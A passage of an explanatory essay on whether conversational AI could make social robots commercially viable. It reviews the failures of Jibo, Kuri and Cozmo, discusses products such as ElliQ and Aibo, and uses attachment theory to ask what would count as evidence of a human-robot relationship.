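# Whether conversational AI could make social robots viable by giving people the sense of a relationship

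## Social robots and the claim that conversation could make them viable

A social robot is a machine built to interact with people through social signals such as speech, gaze, gesture or touch. A companion robot is a social robot meant mainly for company rather than chores or information. In the 1990s Cynthia Breazeal, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built Kismet, an infant-like robot that researchers generally count as the first social robot. Social robots have sold poorly. In Popular Science's *Jibo Creator Cynthia Breazeal Is Building A Robot For Every Home* (2016), Breazeal forecast that they were "going to be ubiquitous soon". Five years later, in *Why Do All Social Robots Fail In The Market* (2021), the roboticist Christoph Bartneck observed that almost all had failed commercially, including models from large firms such as NEC, Mitsubishi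 and Bosch.

Language models have revived the hope that social robots could become viable. These systems are trained on large amounts of text and generate replies to whatever a person says, so a robot that runs one can talk about nearly any subject. Some roboticists and companies argue that this gives people the sense of a relationship that earlier robots did not provide. The sense of a relationship here means a person's experience of being in a continuing relationship with a machine, whatever the machine itself experiences.

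### Robots, smart speakers and chatbots

ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a talking tabletop robot for older people. It looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head and stands beside a touch screen. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, who has lived with one for about four years. It greets him in the morning, asks how he slept, suggests exercise and plays games with him. Sometimes he has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. He said he felt foolish talking to it at first, but then "it's like you have somebody living with you."

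Sony's Aibo is a robotic pet dog that does no chores and holds no conversations. People at Sony avoid calling it a "product," according to ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026).

The American company Realbotix makes humanoids with lifelike faces. Koetsier (2026), in *Robots*, presents them as robots meant to be friends, an alternative to the humanoids that walk, lift boxes and do laundry. The company's Echo models run on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and Geekweek's *ChatGPT dostał ludzką twarz. Za tego robota zapłacisz 237 tys. zł* reports that they will go on sale in 2027 for $12,000 to $60,000. Humanoids are more familiar in laboratories than in homes. *Large Language Models for Human Robot Interaction* (2024) reports that two of them, Nao and Pepper, were the most common robots in the research it counted, with 11% and 8% of the total.

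Smart speakers also answer aloud, and some now run on language models, but a typical speaker waits for a command and has no face or head to turn. ElliQ lights up or starts talking when someone walks in. Dor Skuler, the founder and chief executive of Intuition Robotics, says the robot initiates around 60% of interactions, as Wessling reports in *Emotional intelligence is ElliQ’s core strength, says Intuition Robotics* (2025).

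A companion chatbot is conversational software, without a robot body, that people buy or use as a friend, partner or confidant. A general-purpose chatbot can become one. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, describes a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who began by asking AI to count the calories in her dogs' food and now has a romantic relationship with a customised version of Claude. That relationship takes place entirely through text or voice, whereas a social robot also has to behave well physically while it talks. Furhat Robotics' *If LLMs are a game-changer for social robots* (2024), a post by a company that makes a talking robot with an animated face, mentions when the robot nods, how often it blinks, where it looks and when it murmurs "hmm". According to the post, a good answer is wasted if the robot stares at the floor while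 giving it.

Specialists define social robots differently. Breazeal, speaking on Pioneers of AI's *How to build robots that can live alongside us*, treats social robotics as a set of capabilities that could equally go into a virtual character. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 86 studies of robots that use language models, excludes chatbots but includes simulated bodies in virtual reality. A strictly physical definition is more useful for judging viability. If software on a phone counted as a social robot, the popularity of chatbots would make social robots viable by definition, even without evidence that the hardware is worth its cost.

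### From scripts to language models

Before language models, designers had two main ways to make a robot talk. *How Can Large Language Models Enable Better Socially Assistive Human-Robot Interaction* (Shi, Landrum and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that give emotional and practical support, describes both. In the first, a hidden person operated the robot and chose its words, a method researchers call "Wizard of Oz". This works for an experiment, but a company cannot put an operator behind every robot it sells. In the second, developers wrote a script with rules that matched what the user might say to prepared replies.

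The number of paths through a scripted conversation grows exponentially with its length. If a person might answer each of a robot's questions in ten different ways, two exchanges have 100 possible paths and five have 100,000. Developers kept the number down by merging paths, steering the user back to a menu of topics, or treating each question as a fresh start, which was common in home robots. In *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri*, a 2019 guest article in IEEE Spectrum, the roboticist Guy Hoffman complained that the robots of that decade could not get beyond a single round of conversation. An owner could not return to yesterday's question about a trip to Florida, and the robot could not connect one story with another.

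A language model avoids the branching because nobody writes its replies beforehand. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model predicts the next fragment of text well. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers makes it respond helpfully instead of merely continuing a text. To reply, the model uses the conversation so far to estimate how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the reply is complete. Because the input includes the earlier turns, the reply can refer back to them.

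Furhat Robotics says that developers no longer need to script an interaction carefully for its robot to hold a flowing conversation. Some products still use scripts, though. Intuition Robotics' announcement of ElliQ 3 describes software that decides from moment to moment whether the robot should perform an action, speak scripted lines or let the language model answer. Leaving everything to the model carries risks. Shi and colleagues point to earlier work with companion robots in which invented facts, outdated information and slow responses could frustrate and confuse users.

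### How little evokes a social response

People responded socially to computers long before computers could converse well. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that took part in typed conversations. It searched each sentence for keywords, then used a template to fit parts of the sentence into a ready-made reply, with the pronouns swapped. If someone typed that a relative hated them, the reply could be a question about why they thought so. When the program found no keyword, it gave a stock reply such as "please go on". Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can answer a statement with a question without knowing anything about the world. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it so that she could continue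 in private.

Thirty years later Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University, collected many experiments on this tendency in their book *The Media Equation* (1996). In one, people worked through a lesson on a computer and then rated how well it had taught them, either on the same machine, on a different machine, or on paper. Those who used the same machine gave kinder ratings, much as people are kinder about a lesson when the teacher asks for their opinion. Yet the participants denied that they would be polite to a computer. The general finding, which researchers call "computers are social actors," is that people apply social rules to a machine that gives a few social cues, without believing that it is a person.

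The effect may fade with familiarity. In a study published in 2023, the psychologist Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment on desktop computers and found no sign of it. She suggested that the original finding holds for technology that is still new to people. The effect does not require speech. Breazeal recalls that visitors in the 1990s treated simple six-legged robots modelled on insects as living things. Owners of robot vacuum cleaners name them, decorate them and sometimes mourn them (Banino, 2026, *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*).

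These findings support the case for companion robots less than they first appear to. A few pronoun swaps or six moving legs can evoke a social response, and the robots that failed in the 2010s evoked one too. Some owners cried when Jibo, Breazeal's tabletop robot, went offline. Since a social response wasn't what those robots lacked, the case for language models has to be that open conversation can sustain for months or years a response that fades with simpler machines.

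### What "viable" means

A social robot is viable if people keep using it after the novelty has worn off, and if someone pays enough to cover the hardware and running costs. The first condition is needed because of the novelty effect, in which people use a new device heavily at first and then much less once it becomes familiar, so strong sales in a robot's first month are weak evidence that it is viable.

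The second condition uses the word "someone" because the payer is often not the user. Intuition Robotics charges a $250 initiation fee for ElliQ and at least $40 a month, or at least $730 in the first year, including the hardware. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that public programmes, among them New York's Office for the Aging, give the robot to older people for free. A public agency that renews such a contract can make a robot viable just as a household can. Viability also depends on what the company spends on the device, the support staff and the computing for each conversation, which the price does not show.

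A viable robot is not necessarily good for its user. Cigarettes harm the people who smoke them and have been viable for more than a century. Jibo failed commercially but may have been good for some of its users. Breazeal's research group kept using it after the company behind it had closed, and she reports that MIT students who had one in their dormitory kept a more positive mood as the semester grew harder.

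A company that earns money from attention has a reason to encourage more use than is good for the user. Ira Renfrew, a co-founder of the company that makes the Familiar, a furry robot due on sale in 2027, told Banino that the right measure of success is "whether you end up more connected to your life", not hours of use. He also said that the business would not profit from time spent with the robot. Buyers will be able to judge that claim better once the company has published its terms.

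### The argument in five premises

Advocates usually state only parts of their case. Set out in full, it runs as follows:

1. Earlier social robots failed largely because they could not sustain a relationship with their owners.
2. Conversation produced by a language model gives people the sense of a relationship.
3. A robot's body adds something that the same conversation on a phone lacks.
4. People keep using such robots after the novelty has gone, and someone pays enough to cover the costs.
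5. The harms do not defeat the case.

If all five premises hold, conversational AI can make social robots viable, and in a desirable way. Premise 4 is close to the conclusion and could be true for reasons unrelated to conversation, so evidence of sales or continued use is not enough to support the whole argument.

Skuler comes close to asserting the second premise. He told Wessling that recent advances in generative AI were a "radical change" for social robots, and that ElliQ becomes "at the very least, a friend and a roommate". He sells the robot, which is a reason to discount his enthusiasm. But he also said that simply putting ChatGPT on ElliQ would not enable it to build meaningful relationships, and this qualification deserves more weight because it runs against the easy sales pitch. His company wrote separate software to decide when the robot should start a conversation and which memory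 to bring up. Oitzman and Demaitre (2026) report that by January 2026 this software was coordinating several language models. Skuler therefore defends a weaker premise, that a language model is one necessary part among several. Breazeal is more reserved still. She says that people constantly adjust to each other's tone and gestures while they talk, whereas talking to current AI feels like chess, with each side making one move at a time.

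The Familiar also challenges the second premise. Its makers, led by Colin Angle, the former chief executive of the robot vacuum company iRobot, want people to bond with it but deliberately designed it not to speak. According to daily.dev's *Familiar Machines and Magic Brings AI to Life At Home*, it communicates with its tail, ears and face. If it holds people's interest for years while they stop using talking robots, advocates of conversation will have been wrong about what makes social robots viable.

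The third premise requires comparing the robot with a phone. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) summarises research showing that users of Replika, a companion chatbot, form relationships with it that deepen as they disclose more about themselves. They do so without buying any hardware. Such findings support the idea that conversation can sustain a relationship, but they also raise the standard a robot has to meet, because a body that makes the experience only slightly better would hardly justify a price of $12,000.

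The same research describes people who came to feel obliged to look after the chatbot's supposed needs. This is part of the worry behind the fifth premise. So is emotional dependence, in which a person relies on a machine for comfort or mood, cannot easily cut back, and does so at the expense of other parts of life. Some critics object to the design itself. An essay in TIME argues that social robots are built to make people believe the robots love them. Ethicists disagree about whether that amounts to deception. *Social Robots and Society* sets out the dispute between those who think it is a mistake to treat a robot as human-like and those who find it useful or fitting.

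Bartneck, who helped to develop an early social robot called iCat at Philips, doubts both the forecast and the goal. In a talk published as *Where Are The Robots We Were Promised?* (2024), he recalled a BBC programme from 1966, the year of ELIZA, in which an inventor said that his household robot was nearly finished and needed only another million pounds. He said that people who now expect a breakthrough from combining robot hardware with language models are repeating that mistake. He accepted that a robot could talk with old people, but asked, "are we not just replacing one loneliness with another"? The comparison with 1966 is weaker for conversation than for chores, because conversational AI already works well enough for ordinary people to use it every day. His question about loneliness would remain even if robots conversed well.

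The first premise is a historical claim, and there are competing explanations. Hoffman's colleagues variously blamed immature technology, exaggerated promises, the lack of any real need for a home robot, and competition from voice assistants. Better conversation would help with the immature technology, but it wouldn't create a need for home robots, and it might strengthen the competition, since voice assistants can run on the same language models.

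## Why Jibo, Kuri and Cozmo failed

Between July 2018 and May 2019 the three best-known makers of social robots for American homes stopped work. Jibo talked and cost about $900. Kuri mostly chirped and cost about $700. Cozmo was a $180 toy, and its maker, Anki, also sold a more grown-up version called Vector. If the first premise is right that robots like these failed largely because they could not sustain a relationship with their owners, all three histories should show that weakness.

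### Jibo

The fullest account of Jibo is in *Why Startups Fail*, by the Harvard Business School professor Tom Eisenmann. Breazeal and a co-founder raised $2.2 million in 2013 and first pitched the robot as a companion for older people. Investors in consumer electronics had no interest in that market, and the few who funded products for older people found the technology daunting. The founders then pitched Jibo as a robot for the family kitchen that would get squabbling siblings and surly teenagers talking. Investors still wanted proof of demand, so the company opened a crowdfunding campaign in July 2014. It received 4,800 pre-orders in three months, exceeding its goal of 3,000, and delivery was set for the 2015 holidays. Eisenmann gives the price as $599, while Fortune (2014) reported $499.

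Jibo went on sale in September 2017, nearly two years late, at $899. Steve Chambers, the chief executive, had allowed for parts costing 2.5 times the original estimate and for development taking twice as long. Both overran by a factor of four. The screens, motors and chips were standard parts, so manufacturing was not the obstacle. But the company had chosen sensors tuned to office lighting, and better ones needed more processing power. The engineers also struggled with the middleware, which processes sensor data for the robot's applications. It had to track faces, locate sounds and produce expressive movements in real time, when cloud services for such work were only just appearing. Chambers said the company lost more than a year working out how much software to run on the robot itself.

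Jibo's maker raised nearly $73 million in venture capital, according to The Robot Report. Its revenue in the first year of sales was $5 million, a third of what it had expected and equal to fewer than 6,000 robots at full price. It laid off most of its staff in June 2018 and later sold its assets to an investment firm. In 2020 NTT Disruption, part of a Japanese telecommunications group, acquired what remained. The head of the project at NTT Disruption told Bartneck that it would aim Jibo at hospitals, insurers and schools, because the original company had tried to do too many things for too many kinds of household.

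### Kuri

Mayfield Robotics, a start-up backed by the German engineering company Bosch, presented Kuri, a 20-inch robot on wheels, in January 2017. Kuri could patrol a home, send video to its owner, play music and respond to voice commands. According to Fortune (2017), it was meant to provide companionship through chirps, beeps and expressions rather than conversation. Former Pixar animators helped give it a character.

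Very few people lived with a Kuri. Mayfield shipped robots to its first customers in the winter of 2017–18, as Quartz reported, and was preparing a second batch in June 2018. In July it stopped production, held back the robots it had already built and offered refunds to every buyer, including those who had received a Kuri. Bosch usually absorbed its start-ups into existing business units but found none that suited Mayfield, according to *Kuri robot canceled and operations halted at Mayfield Robotics* (Crowe, 2018). Mayfield had been looking for outside partners since late 2017. It talked to dozens of companies without reaching an agreement, and announced in August that it would close by the end of October.

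### Cozmo and Vector

Anki was a far larger business. It started with phone-controlled racing cars in 2013, added Cozmo in October 2016 and launched Vector in October 2018 at $249. Revenue reached nearly $100 million in 2017, and Cozmo was the top-selling toy on Amazon that year, according to VentureBeat.

Reports of how many robots Anki sold differ. Ackerman and Guizzo, writing in IEEE Spectrum, reported that it had sold 1.5 million by late 2018, including hundreds of thousands of Cozmos. *Anki's robots Cozmo and Vector coming back to life, moving to Pittsburgh* (2020), an announcement by Digital Dream Labs, which bought Anki's assets, gives a figure of more than 1.5 million for Cozmo alone. Boris Sofman, Anki's chief executive, gave a total of 3.5 million "devices and robots" in a farewell post reprinted in Crowe's *Anki co-founder addresses consumer robotics company closing* (2019). Even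 the lowest figure for Cozmo is many times Jibo's sales.

Anki raised around $200 million and still needed more. *Anki to Shut Down* reports that it took in $17 million in September 2018, but another round of $28 million apparently never closed. In April 2019 a deal with a strategic investor collapsed at the last minute, and Anki laid off nearly 200 employees within days. Axios' *Failed consumer robot startup Anki shows challenge of kids' tech* (2019) reports that the company had hoped to build something like Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*. Anki thought such a robot was a decade away and planned to fund itself until then by selling simpler ones.

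All three companies closed when they could not get more money, but that does not explain much. Eisenmann says that blaming Jibo's failure on running out of cash is like a coroner reporting that someone died from loss of blood.

### Limited conversation

Like Hoffman, Gizmodo complained that talk with home robots and voice assistants ended after a single round. Its survey of the bad year of 2018 argued that people would not buy a companion robot unless the relationship felt satisfying. Jibo's owners described the problem in comments under The Robot Report's article. One wanted to tell the robot never to repeat a particular bad joke, but couldn't. Another household grew so tired of Jibo's daily offer to play "Word of the Day" that they put the robot in the garage.

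This limit did not stop other machines from selling. Amazon's Echo had the same limit, and *Smartphone-based Home Robotics* (2018) puts its sales at 44 million, against about 10,000 for the humanoid Nao. Cozmo needed added software to recognise speech at all, but it easily outsold Jibo. Cozmo's low price accounts for much of that difference, so conversation may still have had value, but its sales show that a robot could reach hundreds of thousands of homes without it.

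The timing also fits poorly with the first premise. Jibo went on sale to the general public in October 2017, and the company began laying people off that December, according to *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*, an essay by a reviewer who kept his Jibo for more than a year. Two months is very little time for owners to discover that a relationship will not last. Bad reviews could have warned other buyers sooner, but the main objections in the reviews Bartneck collected were that Jibo was expensive and did little. Kuri is a clearer case because Mayfield was already searching for partners when its first customers were just starting to receive their robots, so disappointment among owners cannot have started its troubles.

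### Cheap smart speakers

Amazon launched the $200 Echo in November 2014, four months after Jibo's campaign opened. By the time Jibo reached its buyers, it cost 18 times as much as some of the speakers that reviewers compared it with. Those speakers could already give the news and weather, set timers and play music. Lundy Lewis, a professor who ran three experiments with Jibo, told Bartneck that once the novelty had gone it was "sort of a fancy echo dot". Meekins, a roboticist who had abandoned home robots of his own, wrote in *Jibo's goodbye* (2019) that the phone used to set up Jibo could do everything Jibo did.

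The speakers also attracted the developers Jibo needed. Breazeal had planned for outside developers to add most of the robot's skills. But a developer gains more by writing for millions of speakers than for a few thousand robots, and by 2018 Alexa, the Echo's voice assistant, had about 20,000 add-on skills. Each skill made the speakers more useful, which increased sales and attracted more developers.

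Competition from smart speakers is the best explanation of Jibo's failure, and O'Brien (2019), in *Dreams of ubiquitous social robots still aren't coming true*, applies it to all three companies. But it fits Cozmo badly, because Cozmo was mostly a children's toy and a smart speaker is no substitute for one. The technology analyst Carolina Milanesi told O'Brien that her 11-year-old daughter's Cozmo had sat unused on a nightstand for six months because the girl cared only about the video game *Fortnite*. Anki's Vector came closer to competing with the speakers, and by early 2019 it had Alexa built in. Anki closed a few months later, too soon to tell whether the combination would have sold.

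### Expectations raised by a lifelike form

Amro Najjar, a researcher at the University of Luxembourg who studied several of these failures, told Bartneck that people form their expectations of robots from films and advertising, and then from the robot's appearance. If it looks human, they assume it understands speech as easily as a person does. When it mishears them, they are more disappointed than they would be with a device that looked like a plain box.

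Advertising made this worse. Jibo launched with few of the skills its campaign had promised. Anki had accurately sold Cozmo as a toy, but it called Vector "a living character in your home". In *Jumpstarting the social robotics market*, Crowe (2018) warned at Vector's launch that Anki was repeating Jibo's mistake.

Frédéric Kaplan, who worked on the robot dog Aibo at Sony's research laboratory in Paris, thought that an animal form avoids excessive expectations. People who live with dogs know that a dog can be clever without understanding everything they say. But Mayfield described Kuri as closer to an intelligent pet than a robot butler, and it still failed. Excessive expectations help explain why people who bought Jibo were angry, but they explain much less about Kuri's failure, because hardly anyone received one.

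### Delay, hardware cost and income after the sale

Delay hurt Jibo most, because smart speakers arrived while it was still in development. The company also cancelled orders from 45 countries in 2016 after deciding the robot would not work well enough there. Anki had no comparable problem, because it had been selling products since 2013.

Hardware cost affected every company. Kaplan told Bartneck that smartphones had made computers and cameras cheap, but that the high-quality motors a lifelike robot needs were still expensive. Jibo turned its body on three motorised axes, and a former employee told The Robot Report that the company had considered a cheaper system. The company was already marketing the robot at a loss, according to InnovationLeader.

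Hoffman, writing in IEEE Spectrum, doubted that price was the fundamental problem, because Anki went out of business while selling a robot for $250. VentureBeat thought even Anki's prices were high enough to slow sales. Both views make sense if buyers judge a price by what the robot does for them. In the same year, iRobot's top robot vacuum cost $950, more than a Jibo, and vacuums were the only home robots that sold widely.

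The effect of having no income after the sale is harder to assess. Buyers paid once for a robot that depended on the company's servers for as long as they kept it. Anki said in its closing statement that it lacked the funding "to support a hardware and software business", but did not separate the cost of the two. Jibo's servers kept running for months after the company's assets had changed hands, so they were probably a small expense compared with the staff who had been developing the robot. Without a subscription, the company also earned no more from an owner who formed a strong bond with Jibo and talked to it every day for a year than from one who put it in the attic after a week.

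### Owners who cared about their robots

Hoffman, who co-founded a social robotics company in 2012 and closed it two years later, concluded that the emotional side of the failed robots had worked. His main example is Tom Guarriello, an admitted cynic, who choked up when Jibo said goodbye and spoke on a podcast about the robot's emotional effect on him and his partner. Hoffman denied that novelty could explain such reactions, since engineers who have worked with robots for decades still smile at an odd gesture. He argued that a physical thing moving around in someone's home affects people emotionally in a way no bodiless voice can match. He called his own evidence anecdotal but also pointed to a large body of academic research.

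If Hoffman is right, the first premise is too strong. Some owners bonded with their robots and the companies still failed, so the lack of a relationship cannot be the whole cause.

Defenders of the premise can reply that too few people bonded with the robots. Eisenmann takes roughly this view of Jibo, arguing that customers who wanted companionship loved it but that there weren't enough of them to sustain the company. Or the bonds may have been too shallow to last, since people can evidently be sad to lose a robot that they did not much enjoy living with. WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; ‘simulated love is never love’* describes Christal White, a Texan who had kept a Jibo in her home office for more than two years. It played word games with her children but interrupted her conference calls, and she and her husband had already talked about moving it to an empty guest bedroom when they heard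 that it would shut down. A comment under Guarriello's name on The Robot Report's 2018 article calls living with Jibo "not a happy experience", because it reminded him every day how limited "the poor little creature" was.

Hoffman accepts part of this reply. He wrote that the dialogue software of the time was not good enough for meaningful relationships, and that the robots' repetitive gestures and speech seemed canned, which stopped people from staying engaged. He seems to think the robots could start a bond but not keep it going.

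It matters which reply is correct, because better conversation might deepen shallow bonds but wouldn't help if too few people wanted a robot companion in the first place. The Cozmo left on the nightstand fits the explanation that bonds were shallow. Jibo's weak sales from the start suggest that too few people wanted one, though a more capable robot might have found more buyers at the same price. *Usability Squared* (2019), a paper on robotics research, similarly concludes that most failed robotics companies could build their technology but were selling something people didn't want.

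Hoffman also saw remedies other than more intelligence. Card games and soap operas hold people's interest for years even though they are repetitive, so he suggested hiring storytellers to give robots long plots that draw owners in. He also wanted designers to make robots part of a larger service, as Amazon had done with the Echo, instead of selling each robot as a product that had to be worth buying on its own.

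### Aibo, the partial exception

Bartneck allowed one probable exception to his rule that social robots fail, Sony's robot dog Aibo. Sony sold it from 1999 to 2006 and brought it back in 2018. Kaplan recalled that the first line sold about 200,000, though he said he had no exact figures. When Bartneck suggested that this could have been a viable business in itself, Kaplan replied that Sony measured Aibo against the PlayStation. Sony had also hoped that companies such as Honda or Microsoft would release rival robots and help create a market. None did, and new management cut products that brought in little direct revenue.

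The revived Aibo sold 20,000 units in Japan within months. In the United States it cost $2,900 with three years of cloud service included, so buyers paid some of the running costs in advance. ABC News was still covering it as Sony's companion robot in November 2026. Robert Cheek, a robotics analyst at Hyundai, admired Aibo but told Bartneck that it was "absolutely not" a financial success. He saw it as marketing and research spending by a company that could afford it and wanted to look innovative. Cheek was judging from outside Sony, but if he was right, Aibo lasted because it had a rich parent company, which Jibo and Anki lacked and Kuri lost when Bosch withdrew.

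Aibo also complicates the role of conversation, since some people were willing to pay a high price for it even though it could not converse. Kaplan's team wanted it to change with experience, so that an owner would refuse a new Aibo because the time spent with the old one had made it unique. This was an attempt to sustain a relationship through shared history alone, and it is uncertain how far Sony achieved it.

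### What better conversation could and could not fix

A language model removes the limit that Gizmodo and Hoffman complained about, and if its developers give it a memory, it can also remember that an owner dislikes a joke. That would have helped the people who got tired of Jibo, and perhaps some of the older children who lost interest in Cozmo. It would also have narrowed the gap between how well Jibo seemed to understand speech and how well it did. But fluent talk also creates new expectations, so someone who has just had a sympathetic conversation with a robot about a bad back may be more disappointed that it cannot fetch a cushion.

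Conversational AI does little to help social robots compete with smart speakers, which can use the same models. It does not lower the price of motors or the cost of a sales network, and it does not guarantee a patient investor. A language model would have saved Jibo's engineers some script-writing, but they lost most of their time on sensors and on software for faces, sounds and movement. Running costs would probably have been higher, because generating a reply takes more computing than playing a recorded line. A company that sold a conversational robot for a one-time price, with no subscription, would therefore lose more money on the owners who talked to it most.

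The first premise is therefore too strong. Not holding people's interest was one of several reasons Jibo failed, and probably Cozmo too, and it is the one language models are best placed to address. It cannot explain Kuri's failure, because Kuri ran out of backers before more than a few people had taken one home.

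## What counts as a relationship with a machine

Some Jibo owners grieved for a robot they were using much less than before. Researchers disagree about what "relationship" means, and whether these owners had one with the robot depends on the definition. To test the second premise, that a language model's conversation gives people the sense of a relationship, researchers must first decide what would count as evidence.

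### Terms that studies run together

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to something that is not human. An owner who gives a vacuum cleaner a name and a gender is doing it. Robot researchers study it constantly, but Damholdt, Quick and colleagues (2023), in *A Scoping Review of HRI Research on ‘Anthropomorphism’*, found conceptual problems in how they use the term, and these led to flaws in their methods. (HRI is human-robot interaction, the name of the field.)

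Social presence is the feeling that another social being is there. It can arise within seconds and end when the robot leaves the room. A hotel guest may feel it strongly with a robot at the reception desk and never think of the machine again.

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided tie to a media figure, such as a viewer's feeling of knowing a television presenter who doesn't know the viewer exists. The term fits robots awkwardly because they answer. *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?*, a research review, found that researchers tend to misconstrue the concept when they apply it to more interactive machines. Part of the trouble is that "one-sided" can mean that the other party never replies, which is true of the presenter, or that it feels nothing in return, which is probably true of the robot.

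Companionship is a broader idea. Banks and Li (2025), in *Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Measurement of Machine Companionship*, define it as a coordinated connection between a human and a machine that unfolds over time, feels positive to the person and is "autotelic", meaning that people engage in it for its own sake. They deliberately leave out whether the connection is authentic. This definition comes closest to the sense of a relationship, since both depend on the person's experience, but it excludes unhappy cases. Someone who resents a robot and still cannot stop talking to it might well say she has a relationship with it, even though it doesn't meet this definition of companionship.

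The two remaining terms have stricter definitions. An affective social bond is a lasting tie to a particular partner whose presence measurably regulates a person's emotional and bodily state. Attachment is a lasting tie to a particular figure whom a person seeks for comfort under stress and relies on as a base for exploring. A high score for anthropomorphism or social presence is not evidence of either.

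### Ainsworth's criteria

Attachment theory began with the British psychiatrist John Bowlby, who described an infant's tie to its caregiver as a control system, like a thermostat. The infant keeps track of whether the caregiver is within reach. When danger, illness, tiredness or separation makes it feel insecure, it cries or crawls until the caregiver is close again.

The psychologist Mary Ainsworth tested Bowlby's theory by observing mothers and infants at home and in the laboratory. In *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989) she extended it to adults and placed attachment within a wider class of ties that she called affectional bonds. An affectional bond meets five criteria:

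1. It lasts.
2. It is to a specific figure whom nobody else can fully replace.
3. It matters emotionally.
4. The person wants to stay close to the figure or in contact with it.
5. Involuntary separation causes distress.

The sixth criterion, security, turns an affectional bond into an attachment. The person looks to the partner for security and comfort, and with that support can confidently do other things. Ainsworth required only that the person seek security, not find it, because some people are attached to figures who do not reliably comfort them.

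A tie can be strong and still fail the sixth criterion. A mother's bond to her baby is not normally an attachment, because she does not rely on the baby for her own security. The owner of a robot that acts needy may likewise bond with it without relying on it for security. Rabb, Law and colleagues note in *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction* that some people take on the role of protecting, teaching or caring for their robots.

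Ainsworth also distinguished bonds from relationships. A relationship involves two parties, but a bond exists in one person's mind, so a person can have a bond to a robot that has none to them. Psychologists have applied attachment theory to pets, objects and God. Rabb and colleagues describe experiments in which people scored higher on a measure of attachment to objects after being reminded that those close to them could be unreliable. The researchers who ran the experiments attributed this to objects always being there. A companion robot is also always there, as long as its servers are running.

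### Khan and Blagrove's four questions

In September 2026, Khan and Blagrove of the University of Warwick turned these criteria into a test for robots. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* sets out four questions about a particular person and a particular machine.

**Is there a tie?** This question covers every affectional-bond criterion except the second. The person must still seek contact voluntarily after the novelty has worn off, which takes at least a few weeks, and researchers should record this from behaviour. They also need to observe distress at a real interruption, such as an outage, and ask whether the relationship matters to the person. Usage totals can mislead. ElliQ often speaks first, so much of the talking in its logs does not show that the owner sought it out.

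For a relationship with a robot to be selective, the person has to prefer that robot to an alternative, ideally a physically identical one that differs only in its history with the person. Biologists run a similar test on animals, giving an animal access to both a familiar partner and a stranger and timing how long it spends beside each. Hours of use with a single robot cannot replace this comparison, because the person had no other robot to choose.

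**What does the robot regulate?** When people face a threat, holding a partner's hand reduces the brain's response to it, but holding a stranger's hand does not. Researchers could look for a similar effect in robot owners by giving them a standard stress test and measuring cortisol, a stress hormone, with and without the robot present. Heart rate or skin conductance would be cheaper to measure. The comparison should include a matched robot that isn't the owner's own, since any friendly machine might be calming. Khan and Blagrove list other possible effects, including less pain and coordinated movement. They count one effect that depends on the particular robot as enough for a bond, and they do not treat several as a stronger bond.

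**Does the robot give security?** To test this, researchers create a mild threat or a difficult task and vary whether the robot is available. If the robot is a safe haven, the person turns to it under stress. A slower heartbeat alone would show only that the robot helps regulate the person's stress. If the robot is a secure base, the person works longer on a hard puzzle when it is there, even if it stays silent, and a matched robot that isn't their own does not have this effect. Most of this needs only a camera, so Khan and Blagrove think this question is the easiest of the four for robotics laboratories to start on.

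The answers lead to six classifications:

| Classification | Tie? | Selective? | Regulates? | Gives security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Yes | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Affective social bond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not established |
| Affiliative preference | Yes | Yes | Not established | Not established |
| Affectional tie | Yes | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Non-specific regulation | Not required | Not established | Yes | Not established |
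| No relationship to classify | Not established | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

"Not established" can mean that the robot failed a test or that nobody ran one. Khan and Blagrove ask researchers to report which, because the two have very different implications.

### What published studies establish

Khan and Blagrove applied the procedure to a sample of published work and found no relationship to classify in seven studies that used the terms "bonding" or "social bonds". In one of these studies, researchers asked 16 people whether they felt a bond with a robot after it gave two speeches of under three minutes each.

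The label sounds harsher than the finding because it describes only the evidence, and the participants may have had ties that nobody measured. A five-month study of toddlers received it because the researchers had not assessed distress at separation or emotional significance. The paper also applies its first question unevenly. It counts a study of families who still had their robot after four years as showing an affectional tie, although no interruption had occurred that could have shown distress.

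Khan and Blagrove's main finding is that no human-robot pair in the published research meets both criteria for an affective social bond. Only one study, of Aibo owners, explicitly established selectivity. The studies with the best physiological evidence do not overlap with those with the best evidence of a lasting tie. Khan and Blagrove did not search the literature systematically, so they could have missed a counterexample, but two wider reviews make one seem unlikely.

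Mitchell and Jeon's *Exploring Emotional Connections* reviews 30 studies of emotional bonds with robots from 2009 to 2024. Sixteen of the studies lasted a day or less, too short to show that a bond lasted, and the longest ran for four months. All 30 relied at least partly on self-reports. Some borrowed a questionnaire about romantic love, others borrowed one about rapport between customers and employees, and two used a scale for attachment to consumer products. Eight used original or unvalidated measures.

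Such measures do not always agree, even within one study. In a study that Mitchell and Jeon include, students built robots over a semester and reported growing affection for them, but their scores on an attachment scale did not correlate significantly with that affection. Khan and Blagrove compare many of these questionnaires to asking people how they feel about cats in general instead of about their own cat.

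Banks and Li found the same inconsistency in research on companionship. They reviewed 71 works and counted more than 50 distinct measured variables, although only 24 of the works had measured people's experience with quantitative self-reports. Five measured attachment in quite different ways, including one that adapted the idea of attachment to a brand. Most of the measures came from research on human relationships, and researchers often had not checked that they worked for machines. If one study reports that a robot increased attachment and another reports that it did not, they may have measured different things.

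### Whether strict criteria exclude too much

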